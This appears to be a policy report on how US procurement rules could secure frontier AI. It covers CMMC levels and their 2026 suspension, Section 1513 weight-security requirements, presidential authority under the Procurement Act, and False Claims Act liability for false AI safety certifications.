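CMMC mostly checks whether contractors follow security rules that already bind them. Those rules protect two kinds of information. Federal contract information is non-public material that the government provides, or a company generates for it, under a contract. Controlled unclassified information is more sensitive and includes material such as technical data with military uses. The Government Accountability Office's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three CMMC levels, each with a set number of controls, which are specific safeguards such as restricting who can log in.

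| Level | Information | Controls | Assessor | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The company itself | Every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company itself, or an accredited outside firm if the information is defense-related | Every three years |
| 3 | Critical controlled unclassified information | The same 110, plus 24 more | The Defense Department's own assessment centre | Every three years |

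The office that needs the product chooses a CMMC level based on the sensitivity of the data, and the contracting officer states it in the solicitation. A bidder must hold that level when the department awards the contract, which makes CMMC an eligibility condition. A contract clause requires the company to maintain the level, and a senior company official must affirm every year that it still complies. An older clause requires contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours.

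The programme's 2024 rule gives a company conditional Level 2 status if it earns at least 80% of the available points and its unmet controls are not among the more important ones. The company lists the unmet controls in a remediation plan and has 180 days to meet them.

### From self-reporting to outside checks, and back

Before CMMC, the department largely relied on contractors to report honestly on their own cybersecurity. In 2019, its inspector general found that contractors did not apply the required controls consistently. Congress ordered a new framework that year, and the department launched CMMC in 2020 with five levels and outside assessments at every level. Contractors, especially the small businesses that make up about three-quarters of the defense supply base, objected to the complexity and cost. The department responded in November 2021 with a simpler design that had three levels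 and let many companies assess themselves.

The contract clause took effect on 10 November 2025. In the first phase, companies assessed themselves. The second phase, due on 10 November 2026, would have required outside assessments of roughly 80,000 companies, according to *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026). Level 3 assessments were to follow in November 2027.

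On 13 July 2026, the department suspended the second phase and ordered a 60-day review of the whole programme. It also told contracting officers to remove outside assessments and Level 3 requirements from solicitations and existing contracts. The 110 controls, the self-assessments, the yearly affirmations and the 72-hour reports remain in force (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*).

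The department's main reason for the suspension was cost. It estimates that an outside assessment costs about $105,000, and that putting the controls in place costs a small business $148,200 in the first year and a larger company $543,400. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports a much higher estimate from the Small Business Administration, of up to $593,800 per small firm. Companies still have to pay for the controls, so by the department's figures the suspension saves a small business about 40% of its first-year costs and a larger company about a sixth.

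There were also too few assessors to complete the necessary evaluations by November, as Kirsten Davies, the Department of War's chief information officer, acknowledged in *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026). GAO counted 92 authorised assessment firms in December 2025. To cover 80,000 companies every three years, each firm would have had to do about 290 assessments a year, or more than one every working day. In a 2025 survey that Poireault cites, only 1% of the contractors surveyed felt fully prepared for an outside assessment.

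The department received more than 1,100 responses during the review, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Contractors had an obvious interest in supporting it. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, argued against loosening the standard. By 27 October, two weeks before the second phase was originally due to start, the review team had outlined several short- and medium-term changes, as Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported.

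Some evidence suggests that outside assessors find problems that companies miss. Fuentes and colleagues cite industry reports that CMMC assessments uncovered export-control violations that the companies did not know about. A developer that misjudges how well it protects its model weights may not learn of the mistake until someone has copied them.

### What Congress ordered for AI

Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 directs the secretary of defense to create a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of AI systems the department acquires. The secretary must then change the department's acquisition rules, or take similar action, to require contractors to follow the framework. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, provides the full text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

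The section covers much more than CMMC does. It applies to a system's "associated components" throughout development and deployment, whether or not they contain government information. It lists model weights, source code, training data and details of the methods used to build the system among these components. The framework must address insider threats, theft, tampering and supply-chain risks, and protection must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering could cause. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, the government networks used for purposes such as intelligence and military command.

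Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the section for closing "a dangerous gap", but the definitions leave part of that gap open. A "covered entity" must have an agreement with the department under which it develops, deploys, stores or hosts the AI. If the department bought the hypothetical $20 million assistant through a reseller, the new rules would reach the developer that held the weights only through a flow-down term.

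The secretary must also weigh the benefits of each requirement against any resulting slowdown in AI development. A developer could use this to argue against expensive measures, such as keeping its most valuable weights on an isolated network. The text allows the department to accept that argument, although doing so would be hard to reconcile with the demand for protection close to that of national security systems.

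Almost a year after the law passed, neither the framework nor the contract requirements appear to be public. The department had to give Congress a status update by 16 June 2026, but Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* notes that the section sets no deadline for the framework or the requirements. CMMC took nearly six years to get from its founding statute to a contract clause. At that pace, contractors would first face the AI requirements in late 2031.

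The July suspension complicates the work further because Section 1513 requires the department to build the framework as an extension of its existing cybersecurity programmes, including CMMC, as far as feasible. If it does so while CMMC relies mainly on self-assessment, developers may end up certifying the security of their own weights. The section does not prevent the department from requiring outside assessments for AI alone, which would be much easier than assessing 80,000 companies.

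### How CMMC compares with RAND's security levels

The best-known scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. The study describes 38 ways to steal weights and sets out five security levels, each defined by the attacker it should stop. CMMC bases its levels on the sensitivity of the information, so any match between the two scales is approximate.

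| RAND level | Attacker it should stop | Closest CMMC level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Level 1 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Level 2 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Level 3, in part |
| 4 | Leading states' intelligence services in routine operations | None |
| 5 | The same services when the theft is a top priority | None |

RAND's study recommended that developers keep weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, give fewer people access, and restrict the connections through which anyone could copy the weights. It concluded that reaching the fifth level would take years of further work and help from the national security community. The European Union's 2025 code of practice also defines security by the attackers it is meant to stop. Developers that sign the code must list those attackers, including insiders.

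CMMC's controls are also old. GAO notes that they are based on a 2020 version of the government's standard, updated in January 2021. A newer version came out in May 2024, but the department had not adopted it when GAO reported in March 2026. Officials at the programme's accreditation and training bodies told GAO that revising the training and exams for a new version could take up to a year. A weight-security standard that changed this slowly would fall behind the models and the attackers who use them.

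### Three ways to steal a model

**A bribed employee.** Suppose a criminal group pays an engineer to copy the weights of the model behind the assistant, and the developer applies CMMC's controls to the system that stores them. Level 2 requires the developer to screen staff before giving them access, limit each person's access to what their job requires, train staff to recognise insider threats and log activity. These controls would stop an employee who didn't need access to the weights for their job, and might help investigators identify the engineer afterwards. They would be much less effective against someone whose job involves handling the weights every day.

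Level 3 adds more monitoring, but it uses only 24 of the 35 enhanced controls in the government's guidance. One of the 11 that the department left out would require two people to approve a sensitive operation. With that control, the criminals would have to bribe or deceive a second employee.

Limiting how fast data can leave the storage system would also help, because a large model's weights take up so much space. If they fill one terabyte, the engineer could send them out in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. At ten megabits per second, the transfer would take more than nine days, which gives the security team time to notice. CMMC requires companies to monitor and control their network traffic but does not set such a limit.

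Level 2 would make an attack by a state intelligence service harder, but a well-funded service could look for an unknown software flaw, compromise a supplier or recruit an insider. The department designed Level 3 with such attackers in mind, and it requires a security team on duty around the clock, active searches for intruders and regular attempts by testers to break in. These measures could defeat some state operations, but RAND's higher levels include further measures, such as encrypting weights even while the model is running. In any case, contracting officers are now removing Level 3 requirements from contracts.

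CMMC would not apply to a training cluster, the large group of linked computers on which a developer trains its models, if the cluster held no government data. GAO explains that controlled unclassified information excludes what a company keeps in its own systems, unless it came from an agency or someone created or held it for one. A developer can put the department's files on a small separate network and get that network certified. The certificate would be accurate, but it would give the department no assurance about the cluster, where a thief could copy every model the company was training.

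If a developer adjusts a commercial model using controlled military data, the adjusted weights may count as protected information, but the original weights, which the developer stores elsewhere, would not. The original weights contain nearly all of the model's general abilities, so a thief who wanted help with cyberattacks would gain almost as much from stealing them.

A proposed government-wide rule, which Fuentes and colleagues say the FAR Council updated in June 2026, would extend similar controls to civilian agencies' contracts. If the agency buying the assistant gave the reseller controlled information from its case files, this rule would also protect only the files, not the model that processes them.

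Section 1513 would do better here, because it covers the weights of any model the department acquires, wherever the developer keeps them. But it would not directly cover a more powerful model in training on the same cluster, which the department has not acquired. Guards and network defenses for the acquired model would protect the other only while both were in the same place. If the developer moved the acquired model to another data centre, the contract would require protection there instead.

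### What a weight-security rule could borrow

The department could keep CMMC's staged levels but base them on what a model can do. A model that gives attackers little help might need only ordinary business security, while one that can carry out complex cyberattacks would need protection against attacks by states. CAISI's test results could help officials assign the level. The requirements would also have to shift from covering systems that hold government information to covering every system that stores the weights or gives someone a way to copy them. The department could apply these requirements to unreleased models too, but it would then be regulating property it had not bought, and section 1513 may not support that.

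Outside assessment would work well for frontier AI, and the reasons for suspending it are much weaker there. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and an assessment costing several times the CMMC figure would be a tiny expense for a developer that spends billions on research. The shortage would be in assessors' skills rather than their numbers, because a firm that can check an office network may never have examined a large training cluster. For the strictest level, the department's own assessment centre could lead the work with specialists from the intelligence agencies.

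The contract clause, the yearly affirmation and the 72-hour incident report could stay almost as they are, and a false affirmation could expose a company to a fraud claim. The three-year cycle would need to be much shorter. Davies herself has criticised CMMC for focusing on security at a single point in time, and section 1513 already calls for the department to evaluate tools for continuous monitoring. A developer should also have to be reassessed when it opens a data centre or gives another company a copy of the weights.

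Remediation plans are harder to justify for model weights. Most suppliers can reasonably be given 180 days to fix a minor security gap, because they can often do so before much harm occurs. But a thief may need only one gap to copy an entire model, and the developer cannot get the copy back. A weight-security clause could still allow time for paperwork and staff training, but the developer should have controls on access, copying and outgoing data in place before the contract begins.

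## Can the president impose these conditions without a new law?

Without a new law, the president can probably order agencies to buy only AI models that government testers have examined, and to attach safety duties to those models. An order that also governed models the government never buys would be much easier to challenge. Either order would rest mainly on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, often called the Procurement Act, and appeals courts disagree about how much power it gives the president.

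### What the Procurement Act says

Congress passed the act to give the government "an economical and efficient system" for buying goods and services. It lets the president set policies that the president "considers necessary to carry out this subtitle", as long as they are consistent with the subtitle. The subtitle is a long set of purchasing rules, including the duty to seek full and open competition. Orders that impose conditions on contractors typically also cite the president's constitutional authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* (2012), but courts have decided most cases mainly by interpreting the statute.

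Some judges read the act broadly, as letting the president impose any condition with a close enough link, or "nexus", to economy and efficiency. A safety condition would then need a plausible argument that it will save money or make purchases work better. Other judges hold that the statement of purpose grants no power, and that the president can only direct agencies in using powers that specific provisions already give them. On this narrower reading, a safety condition needs a provision that would let an agency impose it on its own.

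### Price controls and labor disputes

The broad reading comes from a D.C. Circuit case about inflation, *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (Wright, 1979). In 1978, President Carter set voluntary standards for wage and price increases and required companies with contracts above $5 million to certify that they followed them. A company that broke the standards could lose its contract and future government business. Officials expected the programme to reach 65 to 70% of federal purchasing, about $50 billion. Labor unions sued, and the court upheld the programme. It accepted that some low bidders would lose contracts, but reasoned that the standards would hold down prices in negotiated contracts and that lower inflation would reduce the government's future costs. It also said that the act was not a "blank check" for the president.

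*Kahn* also bears on the disclaimer in Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on voluntary testing. The statute behind Carter's standards provided that "nothing in this Act" authorised mandatory economic controls. Wright found that this did not bar the contract condition, because the condition rested on a different statute. The 2026 disclaimer is similarly limited to one section of the order, so it would not stop the president from requiring tests under the Procurement Act.

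Seventeen years later, the same court struck down President Clinton's order barring agencies from contracting with employers that permanently replaced striking workers. Silberman (1996), in *Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Reich*, held that the courts could review the order and that it conflicted with other federal law. A labor-law note by KMM (2002) explains that the order penalised employers for something the National Labor Relations Act allowed them to do. AI developers have no obvious equivalent to that protection, but Congress could create one by passing a law guaranteeing that testing stays voluntary.

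The D.C. Circuit (2003) upheld an order that required contractors to post notices about workers' union rights. It described the nexus test as so lenient that an order might pass even if it raised purchasing costs. But the court rejected the government's argument that contract conditions deserve less scrutiny because firms can do business elsewhere. It rejected that argument at least for labor law, where a condition works as regulation rather than as an ordinary buyer's choice.

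The Fourth Circuit has applied the test more strictly. In 1981, it refused to let the government impose anti-discrimination duties on an insurer that merely covered contractors' workers, because the link to purchasing costs was too weak. A frontier developer is much closer to the purchase than that insurer was, because the agency is buying the developer's model. But the case would help a developer that objected to duties on models the reseller does not sell.

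### The vaccine mandate

The narrow reading gained support after President Biden ordered agencies in 2021 to require COVID-19 vaccination for contractors' employees. The rule covered people who worked on federal contracts or shared a workplace with those who did. Grant (2022), in *State of Georgia v. President of the United States*, concluded that the president had probably exceeded his authority. She wrote that agencies can set "specific, output-related standards" for the things they buy, but that nothing in the act lets every agency base every purchase on the health of a contractor's workforce. She also applied the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize executive actions of great economic or political importance.

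Grant's example of clear authority, the SECURE Technology Act of 2018, is useful for AI. In that law, Congress let agencies refuse to deal with firms that fail certain cybersecurity qualifications. Grant treated such laws as evidence that Congress legislates when it wants to use contracts for a policy beyond ordinary purchasing.

The Fifth and Sixth Circuits also ruled against the contractor vaccine mandate. The Ninth Circuit upheld it in 2023 but vacated that decision after Biden ended the requirement. In The Regulatory Review's *A Fresh Look at the President's Procurement Power*, Jordan Ascher of the policy group Governing for Impact attributes these losses partly to the mandate's scale and to the fact that it required millions of people to receive a medical treatment. He predicts that courts will hesitate to adopt reasoning that would undo decades of contractor rules.

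### The minimum wage and the appeals courts' split

Later disputes partly supported that prediction. A separate Biden order set a $15 minimum wage, raised annually, for workers on federal contracts. The Tenth Circuit declined to block it in 2024, and the Supreme Court left that decision in place. But the Ninth Circuit ruled against the order in November 2024. According to Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s $15 Federal Contractor Wage Rule Nixed by Ninth Cir*, the majority also faulted the Labor Department for not considering any alternative to $15.

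Three months later, a unanimous panel of the Fifth Circuit upheld the wage order, as Inside Government Contracts' *Fifth Circuit Adds New Wrinkle to Ongoing Fight* (2025) reported. The same court had ruled against the vaccine mandate. But President Trump rescinded the wage order on 14 March 2025, and the court vacated its decision as moot two weeks later, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Texas v. Biden*. The Supreme Court therefore never resolved the disagreement.

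The Eleventh Circuit returned to the subject in April 2026, in a challenge by two builders' associations to a Biden order that the Trump administration had kept. The order requires contractors on construction projects worth $35 million or more to sign project labor agreements, which set terms with unions before work begins. Pryor (2026), in *Associated Builders and Contractors Florida First Coast Chapter v. General Services Administration*, found that the associations were unlikely to win. He reasoned that the act's purchasing rules let agencies include "restrictive provisions or conditions" that they need, so the president can tell agencies which ones to include. He also held that the words "considers necessary" give the president wide discretion, and that the major questions doctrine fits poorly when the government acts as a buyer.

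Pryor did not treat Grant's opinion as binding. One of Grant's two colleagues had agreed only with the result and the other had dissented, so no majority had adopted her interpretation.

A president who wanted AI safety conditions would cite this decision first, but it has limits. The associations brought a facial challenge, which attacks a rule in all its applications and is hard to win. The order also let officials make exceptions when an agreement would harm efficiency or competition, so it could operate lawfully in at least some cases. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins 11th Cir. Case Defending Biden Project Labor Rule* (2026) reports that a third judge would have confined the analysis to the arguments and record in that case. The associations asked the full court for a rehearing in June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project Labor Agreements and Executive Order 14063*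 (2026).

Where a developer sues could therefore matter a great deal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. A developer there could rely on the minimum-wage decision's reasoning, while the government would cite decisions from the D.C., Tenth and Eleventh Circuits.

### Disclosure in 2014 and diversity in 2026

President Obama's Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces order of 2014 resembles some of the AI proposals because it relied on disclosure. It required contractors to report on their compliance with 14 federal labor laws (Manuel and Perry, 2015, *Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces Executive Order*) and contracting officers to consider the reports before awarding contracts. In October 2016, a federal judge in Texas blocked most of the rules a day before they were due to take effect. The judge found that they exceeded the president's authority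 and probably violated free speech by making companies publicize unproven accusations.

Congress then repealed the rules in March 2017 under the Congressional Review Act, which lets it cancel recent regulations by a simple majority. That law also forbids an agency to issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress authorises it. Congress could repeal a regulation on frontier AI in the same way if control of Congress or the White House changed soon after agencies completed it. A later president would then need a statute to bring it back.

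The current test case is Executive Order 14398, which Trump signed in March 2026. It forbids contractors from engaging in "racially discriminatory DEI activities" and requires them to agree to this in writing. Associations of university staff and minority business owners sued, and Democracy Forward (2026), a progressive legal group, argues that the order violates their rights to free speech, free association and due process. They also argue that its threat of fraud liability has no close connection to efficient purchasing.

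On 14 October, Judge Adam Abelson, a federal judge in Maryland, declined to block the order while the case continues. He interpreted it as banning only intentional discrimination that federal law already forbids (Wiessner, 2026, *US judge won't block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors*). Democracy Forward said the ruling also limits the order to a contractor's work on the contract that contains the clause.

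This decision would give little support to most AI safety conditions, because no federal law requires developers to submit models for testing or publish frameworks. The administration's position in these cases may matter more, because it has defended both its own diversity order and Biden's labor order, and the Justice Department could reuse those recent arguments for a safety order.

### How the five conditions would fare

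| Condition | Easiest version to defend | Hardest version to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Testing access | Testers examine the model the agency will use | Testers examine every model the developer trains |
| Passing a test | The product must refuse to help with serious attacks | The developer loses all contracts if any model fails |
| Published framework | The developer files a framework for the supplied model with the agency | The developer publishes a framework for its whole business |
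| Incident reporting | The developer reports failures that could affect the supplied model | The developer reports every failure in its research |
| Weight security | The developer protects the supplied model's weights | The developer protects the weights of all its models |

Requiring access to test a model the agency will use is the easiest condition to defend. An agency that pays $20 million for an assistant has an ordinary interest in learning how it fails, and can save money by finding weaknesses before staff rely on the assistant. This condition would probably be lawful even under Grant's opinion, because the test concerns what the agency is buying. She notes that agencies may specify how a product must perform, including "minimum acceptable standards", which would also support setting a pass mark for the assistant's safeguards.

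Requiring a model to pass a test for dangerous capabilities is harder to justify. An assistant can summarise case files well even if the underlying model knows a lot about biological weapons. The government would have to show that this knowledge creates a risk for the agency, perhaps because an employee or intruder could misuse the assistant. If safeguards prevented such misuse, a bidder could ask why the agency needed to exclude the model.

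Weight security and incident reporting requirements have a reasonable link to the contract when they cover the supplied model. Someone who steals the model's weights can study them for ways to manipulate the model, and an agency cannot protect itself from failures it doesn't know about. Both requirements concern the developer's internal operations, but Grant accepts that contract terms sometimes change how a company runs.

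Duties covering unreleased models are the hardest to defend because the agency has not bought those models. The government's best argument is that developers often keep several models on the same systems, so an intruder who entered through a research project might reach the model behind the agency's assistant and tamper with it. That risk would justify protecting the shared systems, but not a model on a separate network. To cover that model, the government would need a broader argument, such as that a stolen model could be used to attack agencies and cost them money. The court in *Kahn* accepted a similar chain of reasoning about inflation. The Fourth Circuit might find the link too weak, and Grant's approach would require a specific provision giving agencies this power.

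The Regulatory Review article advises officials to build a strong factual record and to draft orders so that if one part is found invalid, the rest remain in force. An AI order that followed this advice would put the duties covering models sold to the government in separate clauses from any company-wide duties. A developer that got the company-wide duties struck down would then still have to let testers examine the models it sells to the government.

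### Acting first through a class deviation

Even if the president has the power, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy Act generally requires agencies to publish purchasing rules for public comment if the rules would significantly affect people outside the agency or impose significant costs on contractors. Such rules normally cannot take effect until 60 days after publication. In urgent and compelling circumstances, an agency can issue a temporary rule first and take comments afterwards.

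Class deviations are faster, because they let contracting officers start using new terms before formal rulemaking. The administration used this method for Executive Order 14398, which Trump signed on 26 March. Morgan Lewis (2026) reported that a deviation to implement the order was in place by April. Agencies had until 24 July, 120 days after the signing, to seek changes to existing contracts.

Nineteen states and Washington, D.C., which also hold federal contracts, say this was unlawful. In *Maryland v. Hegseth*, they challenge how the agencies carried out the order, not the order itself. According to the National Law Review, the states argue that the agencies skipped the required comment process and wrote terms too vague to follow. The government has asked the court to dismiss the case, which was still pending in mid-October. A ruling for the states would make it riskier to introduce AI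 safety conditions by deviation. GSA would be in a better position than most agencies because it took two rounds of comments on its AI clause before issuing it.

Courts also disagree about how far an executive order protects the rule that implements it. The Ninth Circuit warned that agencies could escape their duty to explain a regulation if the president issued an order first. Pryor held that the agencies implementing the labor order had no choice about following a lawful presidential directive, so nobody could fault them for rejecting alternatives. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, an agency that required CAISI testing would have to explain why it did not accept alternatives, such as tests by independent laboratories.

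### Conditions that restrict competition too much

Agencies may include restrictive terms in a solicitation "only to the extent necessary" to meet their needs, or where another law authorises the terms. A company that wants the contract can protest that a term is unduly restrictive. So even if a presidential order survives a general challenge, protests can still defeat its conditions in individual purchases.

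In January 2025, in *MVL USA v. United States*, the Court of Federal Claims ruled for contractors that had protested a requirement for project labor agreements in several solicitations. The agencies' own market research had suggested that the requirement would reduce competition. According to Baker Donelson's *Contractors Continue to Challenge Project Labor Agreements on Large-Scale Federal Construction Projects*, the agencies then cancelled the solicitations or removed the requirement. The executive order behind the requirement stayed in force. In a later dispute over a digitisation contract at the tax agency, the same court found that an executive order did not excuse the agency from competition rules, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

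A bidder for the $20 million assistant might complain that a letter-writing tool doesn't need a developer with a framework for automated AI research. The contracting officer would need to justify the requirement for that specific purchase, and citing the president's order might not be enough. Making the framework an evaluation factor would be safer than making it an eligibility condition, because a bidder without one could still compete and win. Congress has also limited the terms agencies can demand when buying commercial products.

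### Constitutional limits

Nobody has a right to a federal contract, but the government may not use one to make a company give up an unrelated constitutional right. In 2013, the Supreme Court applied this principle, known as the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, to groups that received federal money to fight AIDS. Congress had required them to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court struck the condition down because it controlled what the groups said outside the funded programme.

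A duty to let testers examine the assistant relates to the product being bought, but a clause that made the developer support the president's AI policy, or stop criticising it, would go beyond the purchase. The government also cannot cancel a contract to punish a company for its opinions. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for protected speech. A safety condition with written criteria would be easier to defend against a retaliation claim than one that left the decision to an official's judgment.

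A publication requirement raises a different problem, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts are more willing to let the government make companies state uncontroversial facts about a product than to let it make them publish opinions. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit ruled that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A developer could argue that a safety framework is similar, because it must state which risks are severe and how much danger is acceptable.

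Pryor rejected the builders' free-association claim partly because they never said that their members were engaged in any expression. A developer forced to publish its views on catastrophic risk could make that claim. The Procurement Act also would not clearly support a duty to publish those views. Grant relied on *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown*, a 1979 Supreme Court decision that found no authority in the act for a policy of disclosing contractors' confidential business information to the public.

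An agency can avoid most of this trouble by asking the developer to file its framework confidentially and publish only basic facts, such as whether testers examined the model. Customers and researchers then could not criticise the full framework. Developers that already publish theirs under state law would have less to object to, but could still oppose a federal demand for more detail.

### Tillipman's three routes

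Tillipman describes three ways a voluntary testing programme could become mandatory for companies that sell to the federal government. The dispute over presidential power is mainly about one of them.

Congress can write the condition into statute. Her model is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document that their products complied. The requirement doesn't depend on whether accessibility makes purchasing more efficient, because Congress wrote it into law.

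One route is formal executive action, in which the president signs an order, the Office of Management and Budget turns it into instructions, and agencies add the terms through regulations or deviations. The "unbiased AI" rules took this route. Tillipman gives a second example, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump issued within days of Executive Order 14409. It directs defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with firms that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies, and it also covers subcontractors.

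Agencies could impose these conditions informally, through individual contracting decisions. An agency might give credit for government testing in one solicitation, or a contracting officer might consider a developer's security when judging whether a bidder is fit to perform the contract. A main contractor might also demand the same commitments from its suppliers. Because an agency would be using its own purchasing powers, the limits on the president's authority may never come up. But Tillipman warns that the public would see only fragments of a policy spread over thousands of solicitations and clauses, and that companies would find the policy hard to challenge.

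FedRAMP, the cloud-security programme, began as guidance and became law 11 years later. In December 2011, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to use a common process for assessing cloud security, so that they would not repeat each other's work. The programme began operating in 2012 and had become a practical requirement for cloud sellers well before Congress passed the statute in December 2022. The statute lets an agency presume that a service's existing authorisation is adequate.

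FedRAMP shows that the government can develop a condition without a dedicated law, but FedRAMP built on an earlier statute that already required agencies to protect their information. The 2011 memo set out how to do so for cloud services. A rule on testing the assistant's security could rely on that duty, though the duty would offer much less support for testing whether a model can help design a weapon. Tillipman adds that FedRAMP developed around a public standard, whereas the new federal test for frontier models is classified.

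### What only Congress can supply

Congress can require a safety condition even when an agency does not need it for a given purchase. The ban on unnecessary restrictions has an exception for terms "authorized by law", so a clear statute could protect a company-wide framework or security duty from the kind of bid protests that defeated some labor agreements. The statute could also cover unreleased models without relying on an argument about shared computers. The Constitution would still apply, especially to any requirement that companies publish information.

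Congress has already done part of this for defense contracts through section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense act, so the Defense Department does not need to rely on the Procurement Act to require contractors to secure model weights. Congress has given civilian agencies no equivalent instruction.

Only Congress can impose general duties on developers that refuse federal business, and create civil penalties for breaking them. Congress also controls CAISI's budget, so a president could order many more tests but could not fund the staff to run them. The next president could revoke an AI safety order after developers had spent heavily to meet it, while repealing a statute would take another act of Congress. Between 1992 and 2022, for example, five presidents changed the policy on project labor agreements, which went from a ban to a requirement.

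## Can false safety certifications be punished as fraud?

Once a safety condition is in a contract, the agency relies heavily on the company's word that it complies. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly lies to get federal money owes three times the government's losses, plus penalties. The act could punish a developer that falsely claimed to have let CAISI test a model. It would rarely help against one that called a dangerous model "safe", because that claim is too vague to prove false.

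### How the act works

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to stop large frauds by Civil War contractors. The current version, in the U.S. Code's *Title 31* (2020), covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment or makes a false statement that is material to one. In a case about a safety certification, the government would have to show that the company sought federal money, that its claim or certification was false, that the company knew it was false, and that the falsehood could have influenced the decision to pay.

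The government does not have to prove that the company intended to defraud it. A company also "knows" that a statement is false if it deliberately avoids finding out or recklessly disregards the truth.

A company that loses owes triple damages, the costs of the lawsuit and a penalty for each false claim. The statute sets the penalty at $5,000 to $10,000, before adjustment for inflation. A court can reduce triple damages to double if the company cooperated fully and reported the violation within 30 days of learning about it, before any case began and without knowing of an investigation.

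The act can also apply to a developer that never deals with the government. In the hypothetical $20 million purchase, the reseller sends the invoices, but anyone who "causes" a false claim is also liable. The Department of Justice's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234* describes a settlement with Swiss Automation, which made parts for defense contractors and allegedly caused false claims by failing to protect drawings of those parts. A reseller that honestly passed on a developer's lie would not be liable unless it had ignored clear warnings.

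Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and share in any recovery. Their complaints stay secret for at least 60 days while the government decides whether to take over the case. If it declines, they can continue alone. These suits could matter a great deal for frontier AI, because a developer's engineers may know that the company skipped a test when no government official does.

### What counts as material, and what counts as knowing

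The Supreme Court explained materiality in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). A Massachusetts clinic had billed Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, for treating a teenager who later died. Only one of the five professionals who treated her was properly licensed. The clinic's bills used codes for specific kinds of therapy, and the Court held that such bills can be misleading half-truths if they omit serious violations of staffing rules.

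The Court also called the materiality standard "demanding". A requirement isn't material just because the contract calls it a condition of payment, or because the agency could have refused to pay. Evidence that agencies usually refuse to pay over a certain violation suggests that it is material, while an agency's decision to pay in full despite knowing about the violation is very strong evidence that it isn't. A gun supplier knows that its guns must shoot, even if the contract doesn't say so. But a health contractor that breaks a rule about buying American staplers does not commit fraud merely because the government could have withheld payment. The Energy Department's clause, which states that its neutrality terms are material, would therefore help a fraud case but wouldn't be enough on its own to prove materiality.

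In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023), the Supreme Court considered how to decide whether a company knew its claims were false. Two pharmacy companies had to report their "usual and customary" prices to public health programmes, and allegedly reported much higher prices than many customers paid. Lower courts ruled for the companies because someone could reasonably have taken the phrase to mean full retail prices. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that knowledge depended on what the companies themselves believed when they submitted the claims. It gave the example of a road sign that reads "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds". If a police officer has told a driver that anything over 50 miles per hour is unreasonable, the driver can't defend going 80 by arguing that other people might read the sign differently.

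In a case about AI safety, a developer's internal messages could therefore be important evidence. If its staff wrote that a test did not meet the contract's requirements, the company could not rely on a generous reading of those requirements that its lawyers thought of later.

### Cybersecurity settlements from 2024 to 2026

The closest precedents are cybersecurity cases, in which contractors also vouch for protections that the government seldom sees. Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026) reports that settlements and judgments under the act exceeded $6.8 billion in fiscal 2025 and that whistleblowers filed 1,297 suits, both records. Cybersecurity cases are a small part of this activity, and Hogan Lovells (2026) counted seven cybersecurity settlements in 2025.

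In some of these cases, the company had made an explicit claim about security. According to SecurityWeek, a whistleblower accused the engineering firm MORSECORP of inflating the score it gave its own security. The Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* records that the firm made admissions when it settled. Illumina's case is closer to an AI purchase because it involved a commercial product. GRC Report's *DOJ Cracks Down on Cyber Lapses* describes allegations that Illumina falsely certified that its gene-sequencing systems met recognised security standards.

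Other companies allegedly made false claims just by requesting payment under contracts whose security terms they had not met. The Department of Justice's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026) concerns only one network. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that Penn State allegedly also lacked adequate plans to fix problems it had found.

Whistleblowers started most of the cases. The Department of Justice's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M* covers conduct between 2015 and 2021, and Alston & Bird put the whistleblower's share of the settlement at about 18%, or $1,512,000. Honeywell's whistleblower received a similar percentage. Whistleblowers also brought the housing-aid case in Robinson & Cole's *Department of Justice Maintains Its False Claims Act Enforcement Focus* and the ILC case. Smoak (2026), in *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M*, calls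 the $13 million ILC settlement a record. The exception is LOGZONE, where a Pentagon agency's assessment revealed the company's failings, according to the Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*.

| Company and date | What it told the government | What was allegedly untrue | Sum | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
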